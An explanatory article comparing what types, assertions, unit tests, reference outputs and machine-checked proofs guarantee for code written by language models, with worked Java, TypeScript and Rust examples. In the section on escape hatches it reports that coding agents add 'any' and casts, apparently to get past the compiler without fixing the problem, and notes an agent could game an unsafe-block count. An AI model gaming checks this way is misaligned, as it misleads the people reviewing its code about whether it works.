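# Types, assertions, tests and proofs as checks on code written by language models

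## What a check on a program can guarantee

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software. A person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model writes the code. Whether the user reads that code line by line or never opens it, something besides the model has to show that the program does its job. Programmers already had tools for this: compilers that reject inconsistent code, assertions that stop a program when a condition fails, tests on chosen examples, comparisons with the output of a trusted program, and proofs that a computer checks. A program can pass one of these checks and fail another, because each covers different inputs and a different share of the program's behaviour.

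### How a model writes code

A language model handles text as tokens, short fragments that the software represents as integers. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A coding agent wraps this process in a loop in which the model edits files, runs tools and reads their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex does this. Codex sends the model the user's request along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. After a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. When the record of a session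 exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, which may include an early test failure only in condensed form.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, whether or not the code compiles or passes any tests. The model may well run the tests, read a failure and repair the code before it stops. It may also stop without doing so, and its final message can look much the same in either case.

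Sampling tokens does not guarantee a valid program either. A variable name on line 40 may be legal only because of a declaration on line 3, and the model only makes each token likely given the earlier ones. *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training text contains the tokens of many programs but little of the rules that make them valid. It cites an evaluation in which 24% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, failed to compile on a set of programming exercises. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but sampling alone still cannot rule them out. Constrained decoding adds a check from outside the model that blocks, at each token, any continuation that cannot lead to a valid program. Even a valid program can do the wrong thing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the output of language models "plausible by construction" rather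 than correct by construction, meaning that it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests.

### Specification, check and guarantee

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough that a program can violate it. Many requests to a language model are less precise. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and another gives [1, 3, 4], and both results satisfy the request. Lahiri specifies the second reading with two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. The output [1, 2, 3, 4] violates the first condition because 2 occurs twice in the input.

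A check is a mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects a program, or one run of it. Its guarantee is what must be true of the program, and for which inputs, once the check accepts. A check is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the property it checks for, and complete if it never rejects a program that has the property. Both terms concern only the stated property, so a sound check for the wrong property can still accept wrong programs. No mechanical check can determine whether the property is what the user wanted. As Lahiri writes, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers.

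### Proof and testing before language models

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by running it on examples. Testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that does a billion a second would now finish in about seven months. But a function that takes just two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take the same processor almost 600 years.

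The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing it on all of them amounts to a proof. Few useful programs are small enough for this, and larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. A program with a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be right has a 37% chance of being right. At 99% each, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The formula is a rough guide because it treats errors as independent, but it shows that a high pass rate on the parts doesn't necessarily make the whole likely to be correct.

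Dijkstra concluded that programmers must stop treating a program as a black box. *On the reliability of programs*, another of his papers, describes the alternative of studying the program's internal structure and reasoning that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

Alan Turing sketched a way to do this in a 1949 talk. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the talk, in which Turing compared the task to checking the sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has only the grand total must redo the whole addition at one sitting, because of the carries, but someone who also has each column's total can check small claims such as 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, one at a time. Turing proposed that the programmer supply similar claims about the machine's state at marked points in a program, so that a checker could verify them independently and in any order. One more claim,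 about a quantity that shrinks at every step, would show that the program eventually stops.

Twenty years later, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, by the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, gave such claims a notation and rules of proof. The formula P {Q} R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is an entry assertion (or precondition) and R an exit assertion (or postcondition). Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The exit assertion is that r is less than y and that x = r + y × q. The equation holds at the start, and every pass through the loop preserves it, because r falls by y while y × q rises by y. The loop stops only when r is less than y, so the exit assertion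 is true whenever the program finishes, for any non-negative x and y.

A proof of Hoare's formula does not show that the program stops. With y = 0 the loop runs forever, but the formula is still true because it covers only what holds if the program finishes. Other writers, such as Kodetzki, Bordis and colleagues in *Towards AI-assisted Correctness-by-Construction Software Development*, include termination in the formula, so the reader of a proof has to know which meaning applies.

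Turing's column totals are an early example of a local goal. A local goal is a condition on one part of a program that a checker can verify without running the whole program. A global goal is a condition on the behaviour of the whole program, such as producing the same output as an older program. A coding agent can work toward either, and the choice affects how easily a failure can be traced to its cause and what a success guarantees.

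Proving finished programs correct was laborious, and Dijkstra wanted to reverse the order of work. *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) starts from the specification and derives the program. In its example, one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out. The specification is that n, the number of items, never falls below 0. Adding an item cannot break this condition. Removing one breaks it only when n is 0, so the programmer knows before writing the code that the program must wait at that point. Building a program so that each step keeps it within its specification is called correctness by construction. In the lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra asked that proof and program "grow hand in hand".

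Industry mostly continued to rely on testing, and software became fairly reliable anyway. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, credited careful inspection and review of designs, a wide range of targeted tests, and the steady removal of errors from products in wide use. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, called it a basic mistake to have treated proof and testing as rivals, since they support each other. Hoare argued that tests work because they "test the programmer, not the program". In his account, rigorous testing drives error-prone programmers out of the profession, and the judgment of those who remain makes their programs nearly correct.

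That defence applies poorly to language models. It depends on a person who faces the consequences of a failed test and takes more care over the next program, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Developers can train later models on test results, but such training rewards passing the tests rather than being careful. Lahiri also observes that models generate code faster than people can review it. A passing test on such code is therefore useful only for what it shows about that one program, and Dijkstra's objection is about how little it can show.

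### Five checks compared

The guarantees that checks provide differ in which inputs they cover, how much of the program's behaviour they cover, and what else has to be right for them to hold.

A static type is a label, such as "integer", on a value or function. A compiler checks these labels before the program runs, and a program that passes this check is well-typed. A unit test runs one part of a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A reference output is a trusted program's output that the new program must reproduce.

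| Check | Inputs covered | Behaviour covered | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static type | All | A weak property, such as "any result is an integer" | The type checker and the typing rules |
| Unit test | One | The exact result | The expected result |
| Assertion | Those of every run that reaches it | The stated condition | The condition, and the setting that switches assertions on |
| Reference output | A sample | The whole output | The reference program and the rule for comparing |
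| Machine-checked proof | All that satisfy the entry assertion | The stated property | The proof checker, the specification, the compiler and the hardware |

A type covers every input but barely constrains the output, while a unit test specifies the output completely for one input. An assertion works in production, on inputs that no tester thought of, but Lahiri notes that it slows the program down and detects an error only when some run triggers it.

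How much the first column matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If users behave roughly like the test data, testing a good sample provides substantial assurance, but an attacker looks for the inputs that nobody sampled. Hoare had expected fatal accidents to persuade industry of the need for verification. In 2009 he concluded that hackers had done so instead, by exploiting flaws that no reasonable testing strategy would have removed.

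The last column lists the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Even the strongest check has one. Hoare wrote in 1969 that if the program, compiler and hardware were all proved correct, confidence in the program's results would be limited only by "the reliability of the electronics". Many languages also have escape hatches, features that switch a check off for part of a program, and each use adds that part to the trusted base.

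A language model often writes both a program and its check. If the model has misread the request, the same misreading can enter both, and the program will pass. A check is therefore more useful when its expected result or condition comes from someone else.

### One function under every check

Huang and colleagues give an example small enough to follow through all five checks. They use it to motivate TyFlow, a method in which the model applies typing rules as it writes. The task is a Java function with the description "return the first odd element from a list (-1 by default)". This version is correct:

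```java
int firstOdd(List<Integer> l) {
  for (int i = 0; i < l.size(); i++)
    if (l.get(i) % 2 != 0)
      return l.get(i);
  return -1;
}
```

The loop goes through the positions in the list, which start at 0 in Java, and `l.get(i)` fetches the element at position `i`. Huang and colleagues gave the task to CodeT5, a small model from 2021. On the fourth line, CodeT5 wrote `return num`, but the program has no variable called `num`, so a compiler rejects it. With constrained decoding for types switched on, CodeT5 wrote `return i`, which compiles but returns the position of the odd element instead of the element.

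The code compiles because a position and an element are both integers, and the function is declared only to return an integer. The list holds `Integer` objects while the function returns a plain `int`, and Java converts one to the other automatically. CodeT5 gave the correct expression a low probability, and Huang and colleagues suggest it may not have learned this conversion rule. Blocking the invalid answer then led the model to a similar valid expression that needs no conversion. Current models are far stronger than CodeT5, so this case is weak evidence of how often they make this mistake, but a type check would accept the same error from any author.

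On [2, 3], the wrong version returns 1, the position of the 3, and a unit test that expects 3 fails. On [0, 1] it also returns 1, which is the right answer, so the test passes. The two versions agree whenever the list has no odd element or the first odd element equals its own position. A suite made of the empty list, [2, 4], [0, 1] and [0, 1, 2, 3] would therefore pass, and these are the sort of lists people type as quick examples. Comparison with a reference output would miss the error on the same lists. Random lists of large numbers would expose it almost at once, provided that some of the numbers are odd.

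An exit assertion does not need an expected result for each list. Suppose the programmer asserts that the result is odd or is -1. This weak assertion passes on [2, 3], because the wrong version returns 1, which is odd. It fails only when the first odd element is at an even position, as in [3], where the wrong version returns 0. A full assertion would say that the result equals the first odd element if there is one, and otherwise equals -1. That fails on [2, 3], but checking it requires finding the first odd element, so the assertion is about as long as the function and as easy to get wrong. Even the weak assertion can be written incorrectly. In Java the remainder of -3 divided by 2 is -1, so if the programmer tests for oddness with `result % 2 == 1`, the assertion fails on [-3] even when the function is correct.

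The correct version can be proved to satisfy the full assertion, given an entry assertion that the list exists and has no missing elements. When the loop reaches position `i`, every earlier element is even, because the function would already have returned at an odd one. Any element the loop returns is therefore the first odd one, and the function reaches its last line only when the list has no odd element. For `return i`, the proof would also need the position to equal the element. This is false for [2, 3], so a sound proof checker rejects the proof.

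A proof attempt catches this error even with the weak assertion, because "odd or -1" must then hold for every list, and it fails for [3]. Covering every input makes up for the weak assertion here, but it does not always. A function that ignores the list and always returns -1 satisfies "odd or -1" on every input, so the proof succeeds. Lahiri reports a similar real case, in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the arrays contain.

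| Check | Returns the element (correct) | Returns the position | Always returns -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's type checker | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unit test: [0, 1] gives 1 | Passes | Passes by accident | Fails |
| Unit test: [2, 3] gives 3 | Passes | Fails (gives 1) | Fails |
| Weak exit assertion, run on [2, 3] | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full exit assertion, run on [2, 3] | Passes | Fails | Fails |
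| Full exit assertion, run on [-1] | Passes | Fails (gives 0) | Passes |
| Reference output on [0, 1] and [2, 3] | Matches | Differs on [2, 3] | Differs on both |
| Proof of the weak assertion | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Proof of the full assertion | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

The correct version returns -1 for both [-1] and [2, 4], so a caller who receives -1 cannot tell whether the function found that number or found nothing. None of these checks can find this fault, because the program does exactly what the description asks, so the full assertion passes and the proof succeeds. The mistake is in the specification, and verification, as Hoare wrote in 2009, "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". Whether the mistake matters depends on what the lists can contain, which only the person who asked for the function can say. If the lists hold people's ages, -1 is a safe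 signal, and an entry assertion that no element is negative would record that assumption. If they can contain -1, the function needs a return type with a separate value for "none found".

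## Static types: what the compiler's acceptance proves

Java's type checker accepted CodeT5's wrong version of `firstOdd` because the function returned an integer, as its declaration required. For some languages, researchers have proved exactly what a type checker's acceptance guarantees.

### Type soundness

The proof treats running a program as a series of small steps. The expression `(1 + 2) * 4` becomes `3 * 4` and then `12`. An expression that has finished, such as `12`, is a value. An expression is stuck if it is not a value and the language has no rule for its next step, as when a program tries to add a number to a string. Harper (2016), in *Type Safety*, states the theorem in two parts:

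- **Preservation:** if an expression e has type τ, and one step turns e into e′, then e′ also has type τ.
- **Progress:** if e has type τ, then either e is a value or some step turns it into another expression.

Progress means that a well-typed expression has either finished or can take a step. Preservation means that the result of that step is also well-typed, so both properties apply to it again. A well-typed program therefore never gets stuck, and either ends with a value of the predicted type or runs forever.

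The proof goes through the typing rules one at a time. Software Foundations' *Properties of STLC*, a textbook chapter, does this for a very small language. For example, the typing rule for "if a then b else c" requires a to be a Boolean (true or false) and b and c to have the same type. If a has not finished evaluating, it can take a step. If it has finished, it must be true or false, because no other value has that type, and the language has a rule for each. So the whole expression can always take a step. Both branches have the type that the checker predicted for the whole expression, so stepping to either one preserves the type.

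A single bad typing rule can break the theorem. An exercise in the same chapter adds a rule that gives a type to one Boolean applied to another. The expression `true true` is then well-typed, but no evaluation rule applies to it.

Soundness doesn't guarantee that a program is correct or that it finishes. A function that should return the first odd element but always returns -1 never gets stuck, and neither does an endless loop. Real languages also turn some failures into defined outcomes, which a sound type system permits. In Java, for example, integer division by zero throws an exception, an error that halts the program unless other code handles it.

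Type checkers for practical languages are also incomplete: they reject some programs that would never get stuck. The expression `1 + (if true then 2 else "two")` always gives 3, but a checker that requires both branches to have the same type rejects it. Programmers regularly meet larger versions of this problem, where the checker rejects code they know is safe. Language designers add ways to bypass the checker for these cases.

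### Java, TypeScript, Python and Rust

In Java, a variable of type `List<Integer>` can hold a list of integers or `null`, which stands for no object. The call `firstOdd(null)` therefore compiles, but the program throws an exception when it tries to read the list's size. Java checks many things again while the program runs. For example, a cast is an instruction to treat a value as having another type, and Java usually tests whether the value has that type and throws an exception if it doesn't.

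TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and according to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), it became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. Its type system is unsound on purpose. The design goals of TypeScript list a sound type system as a non-goal and choose a balance between correctness and productivity. TypeScript's *Soundness*, a page of the documentation, gives this example:

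```typescript
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
```

In TypeScript, casting the string "23" to `any` turns off type checking for that value, and a second cast can then label it a number. TypeScript removes the types when it produces JavaScript, so nothing checks the cast at run time. If the result is stored in `usersAge`, the expression `usersAge + 1` gives the string "231". This violates preservation, because the expression has the static type `number` but evaluates to a string.

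The TypeScript compiler can also accept unsound code that contains no cast. In an example from the documentation, a function that registers a handler for mouse events accepts a handler written for keyboard events. When a mouse event arrives, the handler tries to read a key code that the event doesn't have. The `strictFunctionTypes` compiler setting makes this an error. *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues, 2014) presents a sound version of the language, which needed stricter rules in the compiler and extra checks in the compiled program.

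Python runs a program without enforcing its type annotations. A function declared to return an integer can return text, and only a separate checker such as mypy will report the error, if someone runs it. Annotations can also become false as the code changes. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) describes TypeUp, a tool that looks for outdated annotations, and reports that developers merged 72% of the corrections submitted for 25 such annotations unchanged. In one case, developers had added support for lists of strings without updating the annotation.

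Rust has the strongest guarantee of the four. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and which parts may write to it. This rules out data races and use after free, where a program uses memory it has already given back. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* defines a data race as two or more threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) accessing the same memory, where at least one access is a write and at least one is unsynchronised. Both errors are undefined behaviour, after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program does.

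The Rust guarantee applies to code without the keyword `unsafe`, and "safe" has a narrow meaning here. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* includes memory leaks, logic errors that give incorrect results, and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. Rust's *What unsafe does* also lists "Delete the production database" as safe. Arithmetic overflow counts as safe too, though it may stop the program or silently produce a wrong number, depending on how the programmer built it.

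In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had Anthropic's model Claude translate it from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a constant that should have been 2,048 but was a placeholder of 64 in the port. Both are numbers of the right type, so the compiler accepted the placeholder, and Bun's limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects hit the lower limit, which exposed an old error where the code used a position just past the end of a table. Soundness didn't prevent either mistake, but it limited the damage, because Rust stopped the program (a "panic") where the original, in its fastest build, would have written over other memory.

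| Language | What acceptance excludes, without escape hatches | What remains possible | Main escape hatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Most uses of a value as the wrong kind of thing | `null` errors, failed casts, wrong answers, deadlocks | Unchecked casts, reflection |
| TypeScript | Many type errors, with no guarantee | Values that contradict their types, wrong answers | `any`, casts, non-null assertions |
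| Python with a checker | Many type errors in annotated code, with no guarantee | The same, plus everything in unannotated code | `Any`, casts, ignore comments |
| Safe Rust | Use after free, data races and other undefined behaviour | Wrong answers, deadlocks, leaks, panics | `unsafe` |

### A signature that rejects the wrong `firstOdd`

A function's signature is the list of types that it takes and returns. The signature of `firstOdd` promises an integer, and the compiler can hold the function to nothing more. A more general signature promises more. This Java function searches a list of any type T, using a test that the caller supplies:

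```java
<T> Optional<T> findFirst(List<T> l, Predicate<T> test) {
  for (int i = 0; i < l.size(); i++)
    if (test.test(l.get(i)))
      return Optional.of(l.get(i));
  return Optional.empty();
}
```

A `Predicate<T>` is a function that takes a T and returns true or false. An `Optional<T>` either contains a T or is empty. A caller writes `findFirst(numbers, n -> n % 2 != 0)` to find the first odd number.

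CodeT5's mistake would now be `return Optional.of(i)`, and the compiler rejects it. The position `i` is an integer, but the function has to return a T, which could be a string or a bank account. The compiler checks the body once for all possible types, so the body can't rely on T being an integer even if every caller uses integers.

Returning an `Optional<Integer>` also removes the ambiguity of -1. The list [-1] gives a wrapped -1, and [2, 4] gives an empty result. A caller can't add 1 to the result without first unwrapping it, which is a reminder that it may be empty. Java still lets a caller unwrap an empty result without checking, which throws an exception.

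The underlying principle is parametricity. A function that works for every type T cannot create a T, so any T it returns must be one it received. On the list [2, 3], the signature of `firstOdd` allows any of the 2^32 values of a Java `int`. The generic signature allows only 2, 3 or empty, so the compiler rules out every other value without using the meaning of "odd".

But two of the remaining three are wrong. The signature also fits a function that returns the last match, returns the first element that fails the test, or always returns an empty result. The caller's test can be wrong too. For example, `n % 2 == 1` still misses negative odd numbers.

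Parametricity does make these remaining errors easier to find by testing. Suppose the function finishes, uses only its two arguments, and learns about the elements only through the test it is given. On a two-element list, that test has only four possible outcomes: neither element passes, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. One unit test for each outcome is enough to establish what the function does on every two-element list of every type. A list of n elements needs 2^n unit tests, so this is practical only for short lists, but there is no such shortcut for `firstOdd`. The argument is weaker in Java, where a function can inspect any object in other ways, such as converting it to text.

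The signature is a small specification, and someone has to choose it. If a model writes both the signature and the body, it can choose `int` and return the position, and the code will still compile. A person can prevent this by writing the generic signature, a single line here, and leaving only the body to the model.

Some languages allow signatures to say more. *The Specification Spectrum* describes refinement types, which attach a condition to a type, such as requiring an integer to be greater than zero, and dependent types, which can mention values. A dependent type for matrix multiplication can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. A sufficiently detailed type could state that the result of `findFirst` passes the test and that every earlier element fails it. But such types take a lot of effort to write. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete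 formal specification of a messy real application is often longer than the program and harder to write.

### How an escape hatch voids the guarantee

One line is enough to bring the original error back into `findFirst`:

```java
return Optional.of((T) (Object) i);
```

The two casts make the compiler treat the position as a T. Java discards T during compilation and can't check this at run time, so the compiler accepts the line with a warning. On a list of integers, the function silently returns the position again. On a list of strings, the program throws an exception when the caller uses the result as a string. The signature hasn't changed, so a caller who reads only the signature can't tell that the function is wrong.

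How far the damage spreads depends on the language. TypeScript accepts a value of type `any` almost anywhere, and most results computed from it are also `any`, so one use can switch off checking in code far from where it appears. In Rust, the keyword `unsafe` marks a block where the programmer can do things the compiler doesn't verify, such as following a raw memory address. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* makes the programmer responsible for ensuring that safe code can't trigger undefined behaviour through the block. If the programmer gets this wrong, the whole program loses its guarantee, including the parts without `unsafe`.

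The Bun port had an error of this kind. Claude wrote code that called libuv, a C library, to close a connection. libuv closes it a moment later and needs the connection's memory until then. Rust automatically frees memory at the end of the block that owns it, so libuv would have been left with an invalid address, and the memory would then have been freed a second time. The code compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. Sumner reports that a second instance of Claude, given only the change and told to find faults, caught the error before the merge.

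### How often models use escape hatches

The most direct comparison between agents and people is *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026), a study of TypeScript pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The study used search patterns and then a language model to select those that concerned types, leaving 545 by agents and 269 by people. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

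Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, nine times as often as people, who added it 0.24 times. Agents also used more casts and more non-null assertions, which make the compiler treat a value as present. Among the agents, Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added.

Typical pull requests from the two groups differ less than the ninefold ratio suggests. The standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was only 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six uses per pull request. With averages this low, a minority of pull requests must account for most of the additions. Lee and colleagues counted per pull request rather than per line, so larger changes by agents could explain part of the gap. The data also date from October 2025 or earlier, before the current models.

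Lee and colleagues suspected that agents use these constructs to get past the compiler without solving the problem. The counts fit that explanation, but the agents could also be copying habits from their training data or getting tasks where types are harder to write.

They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's, and they worry that type problems are slipping through review. This comparison is misleading because about 72% of the people's pull requests had no decision. Projects rejected only 2.6% of those from people, compared with 42.6% of those from agents. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 91% from people and 52% from agents.

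The evidence on `unsafe` in Rust is more favourable to models, though it lacks a human comparison. *AdaTrans* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates C programs into Rust and repairs its errors. Only 1.19% of the programs that passed validation contained an `unsafe` block. c2rust, a translation tool that follows fixed rules, put 97.94% of its lines inside such blocks.

Bun used `unsafe` far more, with about 13,000 uses by Sumner's count in July 2026. They covered about 4% of 780,000 lines, and 78% of the blocks were a single line. Many of these lines handle an address from C++ or call a C library, which Rust can't check, no matter who writes the code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated in May, compared Bun with similar projects and found that code that works more closely with C has a higher density of `unsafe`. It counted 13,365 uses and estimated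 that about 9,300 could become safe code, while about 4,000 would have to stay. So the boundary with C explains some of the total, and most of the rest comes from choices that the developers could reverse, such as keeping the translation close to the Zig original. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword and leaves memory management to the programmer, so even with 4% of its lines in `unsafe`, the Rust version leaves people much less code to check by hand.

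The audit also found functions that Claude had labelled safe, even though safe code could cause undefined behaviour by misusing them. A count of `unsafe` does not include these functions, and they are more dangerous than the marked blocks because a reviewer has no reason to look at them.

### Restricting escape hatches

The simplest countermeasure is to give the model an instruction. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the written rules given to Claude for the Bun port banned several libraries and the use of raw pointers (unchecked memory addresses) "just to silence" the compiler's ownership checks. The port still ended up with thousands of removable `unsafe` blocks. Nobody repeated the port without the rule, so its effect is unknown. Lee and colleagues also didn't study whether instructions about type safety change what agents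 do.

Another approach gives the agent a count to reduce. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes a tool that reports how often the word `unsafe` occurs in each file, which agents run after their edits. The count is easy to produce, but an agent could lower it by merging ten small blocks into one large one, which would leave more code unchecked. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) rejects the raw count because good refactoring often replaces one `unsafe` function with several narrow `unsafe` blocks, so the count can rise as the code improves. The paper instead tracks specific patterns, such as arithmetic on raw addresses. While agents translated 12,500 lines of C, two stages of this work cut the `unsafe` blocks in one half of the program from about 86 to 40, though this is a before-and-after comparison from a single project.

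*AdaTrans* credits its low rate of `unsafe` code to a component that retrieves examples of safe repairs when the compiler reports a memory error. This is doubtful because the paper's baseline, the same kind of translation without the repair system, produced `unsafe` in 1.05% of programs, slightly less than the full system.

A compiler can also enforce a ban without the model's cooperation. In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject every `unsafe` block in a package, but not in the packages it depends on. A project like Bun can't apply it everywhere, but it can confine the calls to C to a few packages and forbid `unsafe` in the others. TypeScript's strict mode rejects code where the compiler would silently assume `any`, but it still accepts an explicit `any`. A linter, a tool that enforces coding rules, can ban explicit uses too. It would also need a rule against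 `"23" as unknown as number`, which has the same effect without the word `any`.

The best evidence that agents can work under such a ban comes from another language, Scala. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compiled agents' code in a mode that forbids unchecked casts and several other escape hatches, and found no significant loss in task performance.

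## Applying type rules while the model writes

Banning escape hatches makes a compiler's acceptance more informative, but the compiler usually checks the code only after the model has written a whole file. Researchers have tried two ways of applying the same type rules earlier. Constrained decoding checks each token against these rules before adding it to the program. Generative compilation, a method from July 2026, runs the ordinary compiler on unfinished code and passes its error messages to the model.

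### Feedback after the file is finished

In the usual loop, the software compiles each finished file and adds any error messages to the prompt for the next attempt, until the code compiles or the attempts run out. This works with any model and any compiler, because they only exchange text.

The drawback is delay. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example in Rust, shortened here:

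```rust
fn format_message(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
    let urgent = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
    format!("{} {}", urgent, msg)
}
```

The function should remove a header from a message and report whether the header began with "HIGH". On line 2, `tag` borrows the header, which means it refers to those characters in the message without copying them. Line 3 deletes them, and line 4 tries to read them. Rust allows either several read-only borrows of a value at once or a single borrow that can change it, but not both. The borrow from line 2 is still in use on line 4, so the deletion on line 3 breaks this rule and the compiler rejects the function. Using `msg[..HEADER_SIZE].to_string()` on line 2 would fix the error by copying the header.

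The error is already unavoidable on line 4, but the compiler reports it only after the model has finished the file. This hardly matters in a short function, but in a long file the model may write hundreds of lines that depend on the mistake, and the compiler then reports it together with all the errors it causes.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents the error instead of reporting it. In 2022 *Synchromesh* applied rules of syntax, scope and type to the output of GPT-3 and Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the later agent. It covered three specialised languages, including the database language SQL. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, took type rules to a general-purpose language, TypeScript. In one of their examples, the model has written this much:

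```typescript
function isInteger(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The built-in function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. The table gives five ways to continue.

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks | Blocks | A bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allows | Blocks | There is no variable `number` |
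| `()` | Allows | Blocks | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Blocks | The first argument must be a string |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | It converts the number to a string |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. With type constraints it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

To block the first four, the software has to judge unfinished text. If L is the set of valid programs, its prefix language Lᵖ is the set of all texts that some continuation turns into a valid program:

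Lᵖ = { s : there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

The continuation s′ can be empty, so every finished program also belongs to Lᵖ. Constrained decoding then adds a test to the usual sampling of tokens:

1. The software draws a token t to follow the program so far, s.
2. If s followed by t is in Lᵖ, the software adds t to the program and moves on to the next token.
3. If t is the marker that ends the text, the software accepts it only when s is already a complete, valid program.
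4. Otherwise the software sets the probability of t to zero, rescales the rest and draws again.

The empty program is in Lᵖ, and every accepted token keeps the text there. If the process ends by itself, the program must be valid. This is Dijkstra's correctness by construction applied to single tokens, where the whole specification is that the program is well-typed. Redrawing a token takes little compute because it doesn't run the model again. For the smallest model that Mündler and colleagues tested, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

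Step 2 is the hard part. An ordinary compiler can't do it, because it is built for whole programs and would reject almost any unfinished one. Mündler and colleagues wrote a separate checker for part of TypeScript, which has about 11,000 lines, compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler.

In the `parseInt` example, the checker has to decide whether an expression that starts with `num` can still become a string. It searches a graph in which each type is a node and each operation that turns one type into another is an edge, starting at `number`. Reading the member `toString` gives `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function gives `string`, the required type, so the checker allows a dot after `num`. It blocks the comma, which would end the argument while it was still a number.

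The search follows one path at a time and marks the types it has visited to avoid loops. It could still run forever, because every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself, so the search could keep building functions that return functions. The checker therefore skips types that grow much more complex than the start or the goal. It is still sound, since it allows a token only when it has found a real chain, but it is incomplete, since it can miss a chain and block valid code.

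### How well type constraints worked

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so a grammar check could have prevented few of them. When the models wrote code from a description, type constraints cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms across writing and translating code.

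The figures for Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, explain the difference. Only 17 of its 636 attempts at HumanEval failed to compile, while about 130 failed the tests. Repairing every compile error could have raised its pass rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. Type constraints raised it by 2.2 points, from 79.6% to 81.8%. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date, but the largest possible gain is even smaller for a model that makes fewer type errors.

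Some compile errors remained because the model never finished the program. In one case, CodeLlama tried to call `.sort` on a number. The checker blocked this, so the model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding calls such as `.slice` and `.reverse` without finishing the line.

The test design also favoured the method. The checker covered only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let each model write freely, kept every program that compiled, and applied constraints only when the model retried the rest. This imitated a checker for the full language, but it also meant the constraints could never spoil a program that already compiled.

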